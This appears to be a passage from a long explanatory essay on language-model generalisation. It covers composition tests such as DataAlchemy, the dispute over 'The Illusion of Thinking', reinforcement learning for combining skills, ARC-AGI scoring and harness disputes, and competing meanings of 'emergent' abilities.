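The partial credit on new combinations comes largely from the intermediate step. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on every pair except "rotate twice" and then tested that pair, the models wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but almost always got the final answer wrong. In training, a shift had always followed an initial rotation. The models kept to this pattern, so for APPLE they would write NCCYR and then shift it to CCYRN, instead of rotating it again to get back APPLE.

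Even the 0.01% of answers that are correct are coincidences. Rotating ANAN and shifting it both give NANA, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. If the strings have four letters, as in most of the paper's examples, 26 of the 456,976 possible strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported figure.

Models trained only on "rotate, then shift" made the opposite mistake when tested on "shift, then rotate". They always got the intermediate step wrong but the answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Checking only the answers would therefore have suggested perfect generalisation.

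To remove this loophole, Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, since the order of shifting and reversing matters. Models trained on the two operations in one order scored 0% on the other order. When training covered every pair of these operations except reversing twice, the models answered 9.2% of the "reverse twice" problems correctly. A model that wrongly shifted at the second step would still be right 3.8% of the time, when two particular letters of a four-letter string matched. Some of the other correct answers may reflect real composition, but the score is still very low.

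The models also failed to generalise to new lengths. Those trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters, often because they added or dropped letters to produce four. Packing the training text differently, so that training covered a range of lengths, improved the results.

The models failed on unseen operations, but they quickly learned to generalise to the missing combination after further training in which only about 15 in every 100,000 examples used it. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. The result is equally consistent with models that already had most of what they needed and required only a few examples to learn which rule applied.

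Their mathematical account of the decline is less informative than it looks. They give each problem a novelty score $\mathcal{T}$, which counts letters in new positions, new operations and new combinations, and prove that above some threshold $\tau$ the probability of success is at most

$$e^{-\kappa(\mathcal{T}-\tau)}.$$

But the proof assumes exponential decline, because it assumes that each novelty multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1. It also sets $\tau$ to $\ln(\pi_0)/\kappa$, where $\pi_0$ is the probability of success without any novelty. Since $\pi_0$ is at most 1, $\tau$ is never above zero, so the bound describes a decline from the first novelty, with no threshold.

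### Do the results carry over to large models?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" that depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data. They controlled that data, which makes the failures unusually easy to diagnose. But this control also made the data so narrow that training did little to push a model towards learning anything more general.

The composition tests covered two operations and trained on at most three of the four possible pairs. A model can fit three pairs by learning each as a separate routine. In SCAN, the networks generalised to most new "jump" commands once they had seen a few dozen combinations, whereas DataAlchemy's small models saw no comparable variety in training. Likewise, if every training string has four letters, the data can't distinguish "rotate every letter" from "write four rotated letters".

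The 0% scores on unseen operations are even weaker evidence about reasoning. A model trained only on rotations has no information about what the symbol for a shift means, and a person given the same examples couldn't work it out either. For models trained from scratch, only the tests on new combinations of known operations, new lengths and rearranged letters are ones a competent learner could have passed.

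Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. Both scored 100% in distribution, but on new combinations Llama3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%, so pretraining on a vast amount of text did not prevent the failure. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both models scored 0% on one-step problems.

That last result suggests that the fine-tuning is a cause of the failure. Difficulty can't explain it, because one step is easier than two. A model fine-tuned only on two-step problems in an unfamiliar notation may have learned always to write two steps. This is a weakness of narrow fine-tuning, but it is different from an inability to combine operations that a prompt describes in ordinary words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may miss much of the richness of natural language, and that their account is hard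 to test precisely on commercial models because the training data is hidden.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Puzzles can test how commercial models handle longer problems, because testers can make them longer without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap ends, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves with $n$ of each colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

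"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size and checked every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, non-reasoning models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the size where they failed, the reasoning models also wrote shorter reasoning, even though most were well below the output limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

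Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The reply's clearest objection is that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the test counted every one as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version. Their main finding on River Crossing still holds, because the models mostly failed even the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

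Lawsen also argued that models ran out of tokens. The limit was 64,000, and at about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution needs roughly 41,000 and a 13-disk solution 82,000. The revised paper therefore leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where a solution takes about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before reaching it. He suggests that they stop early, and cites an output that includes a statement about stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Early stopping may account for some failures, but it would leave moves out rather than make them wrong, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255.

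A model's score can collapse on longer problems without any sudden change in its ability, because occasional mistakes add up over more moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right, independently of one another, would solve 73% of five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine.

But a constant slip rate doesn't fit Claude's results well. If it solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, the same slip rate per move would give 66% with eight disks, but Shojaee and colleagues found almost no correct eight-disk solutions in its reasoning. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves on a ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 on a twelve-disk one. Errors probably became more frequent as the number of disks grew, perhaps because there was more to keep track of.

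Random choice of tokens was not the main cause of the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling. A model can still make mistakes when it always picks its most probable token.

In his own experiment, Lawsen changed the answer format by asking models for a short Lua program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to estimate accuracy reliably. The models could evidently write a working procedure, but they may have memorised it, since Shojaee and colleagues note that standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in training data.

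Writing the program requires knowing the procedure, while listing the moves requires carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake. The most informative part of the original study is the prompt that included the algorithm, because the models still failed when they didn't have to find a solution themselves. Together with Lawsen's result, this suggests that these models failed because they were poor at executing a long procedure in writing, not because they lacked one. Anyone who needs the moves can run the program, but the failures still matter for judging whether a model can keep track of a long task without that help.

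The puzzles are also hard to compare. Claude failed the 11-move River Crossing but solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi, which Shojaee and colleagues attribute to there being fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles on the web. They had no access to the training data, so this is a guess. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while River Crossing and Blocks World require search. The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, although the simulator accepted both. All the models in the original study date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show where current systems would fail.

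### Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills

If a model knows the steps but does not combine them, further training with reinforcement learning might help, because it rewards a right answer without prescribing how to reach it. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches anything new. Sceptics point out that the trained model's advantage over the original shrinks when both get many attempts at each problem. This suggests that the training mostly increases how often the model gives answers it could already produce.

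Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested new combinations of known steps using functions that transform strings. They define a skill as the ability to predict the output of a function $f$ from its input $x$. Once a model had learned $f$ and $g$ separately, reinforcement learning enabled it to work out combinations $g(f(x))$ that it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions. They conclude that models can acquire new skills in this way by composing old ones.

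This task is close to the DataAlchemy task, but the outcome was the opposite. The models, functions and training methods all differ, so the comparison can't tell us which of them matters. Still, the result shows that language models don't inevitably fail on new combinations of string operations.

The results in mathematics are less encouraging. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated problems from 40 templates and divided generalisation into three types. Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a more complex case, such as counting the rectangles in a regular 12-sided figure after training on octagons. Compositional generalisation combines methods learned separately. Transformative generalisation requires a new approach, such as counting all arrangements and subtracting the invalid ones when the familiar method of listing cases takes too much work.

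In one of their compositional problems, the model has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$. In training, it learns separately to find common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials. To solve the new problem, it has to factorise the polynomials into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$ and recognise $x^2+1$ as the common divisor. The model therefore has to extend the idea of a divisor from whole numbers to polynomials, which takes more than running one method after the other.

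After reinforcement learning on the training problems, Qwen models improved notably on exploratory problems, but had limited gains on compositional problems and almost none on transformative ones. Leading models without this training also did worse as problems became more complex, scoring near zero on the hardest. Sun and colleagues attribute some of these failures to models avoiding tedious calculations rather than making arithmetic errors. Lawsen's explanation for the unfinished Tower of Hanoi solutions is similar.

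Training before reinforcement learning also affects how well a model learns to solve longer problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small arithmetic problems in a finite number system, with each result feeding into the next. The researchers first fine-tuned models on worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on these chains when the worked examples included some two-problem chains, but brought no improvement when they included only single problems, even though the model had all the necessary skills.

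*Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model already sometimes produces. Suppose a model solves each part of a three-part chain 80% of the time but links the parts properly only once in 1,000 attempts, so it solves about one chain in 2,000. With eight attempts per problem, more than 99% of problems will produce no correct answer to reward. Starting with a few worked chains or easier combinations could raise the success rate enough for learning to begin.

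*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them. It recommends training on whole sequences of steps, such as an AI agent using the result of a database search to decide what to put in a calendar, as well as on individual tools.

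A good score on a composition test can be hard to interpret, because a model may combine two skills correctly either by using a general method it has learned or because some stage of its training included that combination. Yuan and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because they controlled which functions and combinations the model had practised. A tester usually can't distinguish them in a commercial model.

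## Testing on tasks the model has never met

Outsiders rarely know a commercial model's training data, so they can't do as Lake and Baroni did with "jump" and withhold chosen combinations from it. They can instead test the model on tasks created after its training ended, or on tasks whose makers have kept them private.

### Questions written after training ended

A time-split test uses only questions that appeared after the developers stopped collecting training data. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, takes problems from programming-contest sites and records when each was published. A tester can score a model separately on problems from before and after its cut-off date, and a sharp fall in score after that date suggests contamination. Newly set competition papers, such as each year's AIME, serve the same purpose in mathematics.

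If the stated cut-off date is right, a model can't have memorised contest questions published after it. But the date may cover only pretraining, with newer material used in fine-tuning, and a model with web access can look up published answers. A new question may also closely repeat an old one. Later models will need newer questions, because they can train on this year's contest.

Tests on new tasks are often small. One year's AIME consists of two papers of 15 questions each. If a model solves 80% of such problems, its score on 30 of them has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. A fall from 80% to 70% between two years could easily be chance, or the second year's papers could be harder.

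A new question can still be in distribution if it is of a familiar kind. A high score on such questions shows only that the model can do more than repeat old answers. Private tasks that need little prior knowledge are meant to be a stronger test of generalisation. The tasks stay out of the training data as long as they remain secret, and because they need few facts, training on most of the web gives a model less of an advantage. Developers can still train on similar tasks, however.

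### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The best-known private tasks belong to the ARC-AGI series, which is based on a definition of intelligence that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by supplying enough training data or building the solution into the system. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

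His measure takes account of three things: the knowledge the system starts with (its priors), the practice or data it receives (its experience), and how far the test departs from what these prepared it for (the generalisation difficulty). For a given level of skill, each task contributes roughly

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Suppose two programs both win 80% of their games at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. They get the same score on a benchmark, but the first scores higher on Chollet's measure, provided it didn't start out knowing more about the game.

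The full definition expresses these quantities in terms of the lengths of the shortest programs that would produce certain results. Nobody can compute those lengths in general, so the ARC-AGI benchmarks only approximate the definition. Their tasks all differ from one another, rely on knowledge that nearly everyone has, and allow little practice.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule, such as deleting everything except the largest shape, and apply it to a new grid. Tasks avoid language and draw on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist or the difference between inside and outside. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with rules that take more steps to work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about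 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), puts GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

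Chollet took o3's result as evidence that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. However, OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training tasks, and *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

Later work shows how much practice alone can raise a score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that the company trained from scratch on ARC data. By the company's own figures, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, and training and testing took little more than four hours on one graphics processor. The model can do almost nothing except ARC puzzles, yet its score was similar to o3's, which had looked like a breakthrough in general reasoning, although o3 was tested on a different set of tasks.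 On ARC-AGI-2, the small model scored about 17%.

### An ARC-AGI-3 environment

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles of earlier versions with small turn-based games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Apart from instructions on how to reply, the official prompt at release stated only that the model was playing a game and that its goal was to win. Each environment has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

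In the environment cd82, the player has to copy a target picture shown in the top left corner. One key rotates a container and another pours paint. The container's direction determines where the paint goes, so the player has to aim it before pouring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out the rotation by step 4 and the pouring by step 6, but never connected them with the target picture. In another environment, ls20, GPT-5.5 inferred that it might be playing the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

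ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that some people without training can solve each one. It does not mean that a typical person could solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the designers considered only those that at least two people had finished.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

The score depends on the number of moves a player needs, as well as on whether it finishes. For level $l$, let $h_l$ be the human baseline and $a_l$ the model's number of moves. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual games, gives the official scorer's rule for a completed level as

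$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

An unfinished level scores zero. If the human baseline is 10 moves, a model that finishes in 20 scores 25%, and one that finishes in 100 would score 1%. On the official leaderboard, the second model would score zero, because the testers stop a level at five times the human baseline, which is 50 moves here. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't count.

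Squaring penalises systems that try moves almost blindly until something works. One such system won a preview competition in 2025, scoring 12.58% with a small network that predicted which moves would change the picture.

The scoring rule has changed since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best result among ten players and that no level could score above 1. The baseline is now the upper median among the people who completed the level. If five people finished in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 25 moves, the baseline rises from 10 to 14, and a model that takes 20 moves scores 49% instead of 25%. The formula in the Foundation's April paper has the square outside the minimum, which would allow 132% on a level, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%, which matches the official scorer.

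Later levels carry more weight. In an environment with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by finishing easy ones in very few moves. A model that completes three of six levels as efficiently as the human baseline scores 6/21, or 29%. If it needs twice as many moves as the baseline, it scores 7%. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

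This formula can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each new generation of a model halves the moves it needs on a level where the human baseline is 10 moves.

| Generation | Moves needed | Efficiency ($h/a$) | Score on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 12.5% | 0% (stopped at 50 moves) |
| 2 | 40 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Every generation improves by the same factor, but the last one adds 75 points. Other metrics can produce such jumps too.

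Squaring can't explain the very low scores at launch, though, because the early models mostly didn't finish the games. Models are limited to five times the human moves, so any completed level scores at least 4%. A model with 0.5% overall must therefore have failed to finish levels carrying at least seven-eighths of the total weight.

### The scores in 2026

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" environments. It doesn't publish them, but it has to send their contents to the model providers' servers, so there is a small risk of leaks. These are some of the verified scores on that set.

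| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from the paper's April revision. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best published score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

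Squaring explains only part of the jump to 30.16%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five environments that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the two September scores. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves and so made fewer requests. With the Provider Adapter, the score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% at all four effort settings in that range.

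ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because a model that beat the human baseline on so many levels could not have averaged only 62.7%.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be only 0.1 points above September's best score, far less than the difference between harnesses, so it is weak evidence that the new model is better.

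Scores are much lower in ARC Prize 2026, a competition with stricter conditions. Entries must play a hidden set of games within nine hours, on a single graphics processor and without internet access, which rules out the large commercial models. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) reports that the winner of the first milestone prize scored 1.21% and that his own later entry scored 16.53%.

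On the 25 public environments, a single run of Banwait's system averaged 63.5%. The private environments are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so some of this gap probably reflects limited generalisation. But the competition set is also larger, with 55 environments sharing the same nine hours, and Banwait's public average does not give later levels extra weight.

### Whether the test measures the model or the harness

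In July 2026, OpenAI objected that ARC Prize's official harness had badly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and kept only its reply, so the model had access to its earlier moves but not to the reasoning behind them.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of turning on two existing settings. One retained the model's reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of cutting it off when the conversation became too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of the cd82 environment, where no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness. Its score on the public environments rose to 38.3%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues,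 gives its score on those environments with the official harness as 13.33%.

OpenAI's claim to have beaten Opus 5 was weaker, because Opus 5's 30.16% came from the harder semi-private set. But the main objection was sound. The two settings contain no information about the games, so the model must have worked out the solutions itself.

Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided testers report the settings and the cost. This makes comparisons between models less even, because providers offer different settings.

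The same distinction applies to Astra's two scores. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because preserving a model's own reasoning doesn't give it instructions for playing the games. If capability means what a model can do under suitable conditions, 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's capability on these games. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models tested on the same harness.

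Other harnesses supply much more. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached about 99% on the public set. However, the team reported this score itself, and it reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the higher result. The ARC Prize Foundation showed how little a public score can mean by releasing a "harness" that gets 100% on the public environments by replaying human solutions.

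The Foundation's best-known argument against specialised harnesses uses results from Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of an environment called TR87, the model scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another environment, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Decoder describes TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar, and the Foundation concludes that success on environments the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

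These two results don't support that conclusion. According to the Foundation's paper, the researchers built the harnesses around the environments ls20, ft09 and vc33, not TR87 or BP35, and had no access to the full public set at the time. The harness therefore generalised unreliably, helping enormously on one environment its designers had not targeted and not at all on the other.

The Foundation also infers that models have no trouble perceiving the grids, since Opus 4.6 could nearly master TR87 with the right strategy. Banwait disagrees. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 as a table of numbers, and it failed after 200 to 300 moves. Given a picture of the same grid, it succeeded in 12 to 24 moves, and when it also had a description of the layout and could write code, it needed 6. He ran only one trial, so the numbers are rough. But the Duke harness let the model process past observations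 with code, so its success shows that a model can overcome the awkward format with help, not how much the format hinders a model without that help.

### Whether a published format stays out of distribution

Once a format is public, developers can produce their own tasks in it. The Foundation describes a loop in which a model generates new tasks and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, the private test tasks may closely resemble something in the training data, even if no developer has seen them.

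The Foundation believes that this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether accidentally or deliberately. As evidence, it cites some of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score.

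ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the private environments different from the public ones, with limited overlap in mechanics, so they are OOD relative to the public set. But if a developer commissioned thousands of other puzzle games for training, the private environments might be in distribution relative to the training data. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the benchmark, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

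Claude Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. ARC Prize attributes its gains on that benchmark to stronger logical reasoning, but results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, give some reason to doubt this. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, but Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on. The gains could also differ because better reasoning helps more on one set of games than on the other.

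The scoring rule counts only the moves made during the test, whereas Chollet's definition also divides by experience gained beforehand. If a model that has practised on a million similar games and one that has never seen such a game need the same number of moves, they get the same score. The human players had prior experience too, since many people have played video games, but nobody had trained them for this format.

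The cleanest measurement therefore comes from models whose training ended before the format was announced. The scores below 1% in March 2026 come closest to meeting this condition, although ARC Prize had released three preview environments in July 2025.

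## What "emergent" means

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 60% in about six months. AI researchers often call an ability emergent when it appears this abruptly. The word has an older, different meaning in physics, and within AI it covers several separate claims.

### The older sense

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws control minds, bodies and inanimate matter, but denied that scientists could therefore work out everything else from those laws. He wrote that "psychology is not applied biology" because large collections of simple parts behave in ways that require new concepts.

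His central idea was broken symmetry. The laws that govern the atoms in a piece of iron favour no direction, and when the iron is hot, the atoms' tiny magnets point in all directions. Below a certain temperature they line up and give the whole piece a north and a south pole, which you could not foresee by looking at a single atom.

### The definition for language models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) applied Anderson's idea to AI in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that only larger models have and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones, which is now the usual definition. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold, then climbs well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* still used this definition in 2026.

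Many of their examples involve few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems and the model's parameters stay fixed. One example is arithmetic. On a mix of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models, released in 2020, scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much training computation as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives GPT-3 accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Current models are far better at arithmetic.

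Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it helps only large models. For example, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with around 100 billion.

### Measuring how abrupt a rise is

Researchers often judge emergence by looking at a graph. BIG-bench, the large collection of language tasks, came with two numerical measures, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the scores of $n$ models from smallest to largest, and let $\Delta_i = y_{i+1} - y_i$ be the step from one model to the next. Linearity $L$ and breakthroughness $B$ are

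$$L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(\Delta_i^2)}}, \qquad B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}(\Delta_i^2)}}.$$

Here $I$ is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the model with the lowest score is larger than the model with the highest. For scores that never fall, $L$ reaches its maximum, the number of steps, when all the steps are equal. $B$ is large when one step is much larger than the typical step.

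| Scores, smallest model to largest | Steps | $L$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 33.3%, 61.7%, 90% | about 28.3 each | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 5, 10, 70 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 1%, 8%, 80% (GPT-3, three-digit addition) | 7, 72 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The measures can't identify the GPT-3 result in the last row as abrupt, because with only three models there are two steps, so the median equals the mean and $B$ always equals $L$. They also don't account for how far apart the models are in size. The step from 6 to 13 billion parameters, which roughly doubles the model, is treated the same as the step from 13 to 175 billion, which makes it more than 13 times larger.

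There is no agreed cut-off for $B$ either. One later analysis counted a result as emergent only if $B$ was above 100. For scores that range from 5% to 90%, this requires a typical step smaller than 0.85 points. Berti and colleagues consider this cut-off too strict and suggest that values from 20 to 100 might also qualify, but $B$ is only 8.5 in their example, which is the second row of the table.

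A different approach is to fit a straight line to the scores and measure how far they deviate from it. O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, did this for four CodeGen models with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters. They found no evidence of emergence in fixing bugs, translating code or describing code changes.

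Their test could hardly have found any, though. It required an average deviation of more than 10 percentage points from the line. If the three smaller models had all scored zero, the largest would have needed to score about 83% to pass that threshold. By their second measure of deviation, even a jump from zero to 100% at the largest size would not have counted. In their bug-fixing example, the largest model matched the reference repair in 1 case out of 100. The models had barely acquired the ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would appear suddenly.

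### Four claims in one word

"Emergent" can mean that an ability is new, that it rises sharply, that nobody forecast the rise, or that developers did not train the model for it. Each can be true without the others.

Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes to memorise a directory of a million phone numbers. The smallest model can recall almost none of them and the largest can recall them all, so complete recall is a new capability. But the models were trained for this task, and if the number recalled grows steadily with the parameter count, the developer could forecast it.

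A score can rise sharply without the model gaining a new ability. Under ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule, for example, steady progress can produce a jump from 25% to 100% on a level the model could already finish. Anyone who knew the formula and the trend could have forecast that jump.

Forecasts can also fail when no new ability appears. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* notes that performance on most of the winning tasks recovered when researchers tried even larger models. Extrapolating the decline would have missed the recovery, even though the small models already had some of the ability and the recovery could have been gradual.

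GPT-3's question answering is an example of an ability that developers did not specifically train for. With a few examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 set records on two question-answering tests, TriviaQA and PIQA, without fine-tuning for either. Wei and colleagues point out that its scores on such tests improved smoothly and predictably with scale. Of the four claims, the claim that an ability was not specifically trained for is the hardest to verify without access to the training data.

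Whether a rise was predictable also depends on how the forecaster extrapolates. From 6 to 13 billion parameters, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose by 7 points. Had it kept gaining at that rate per doubling in size, it would have reached 32% at 175 billion parameters. A straight line through the same two results on the logit scale, which researchers also use for effective robustness, gives 99%. The actual figure was 80%. Two data points are too few to trust either forecast, but the rise looks surprisingly large only by the first method.

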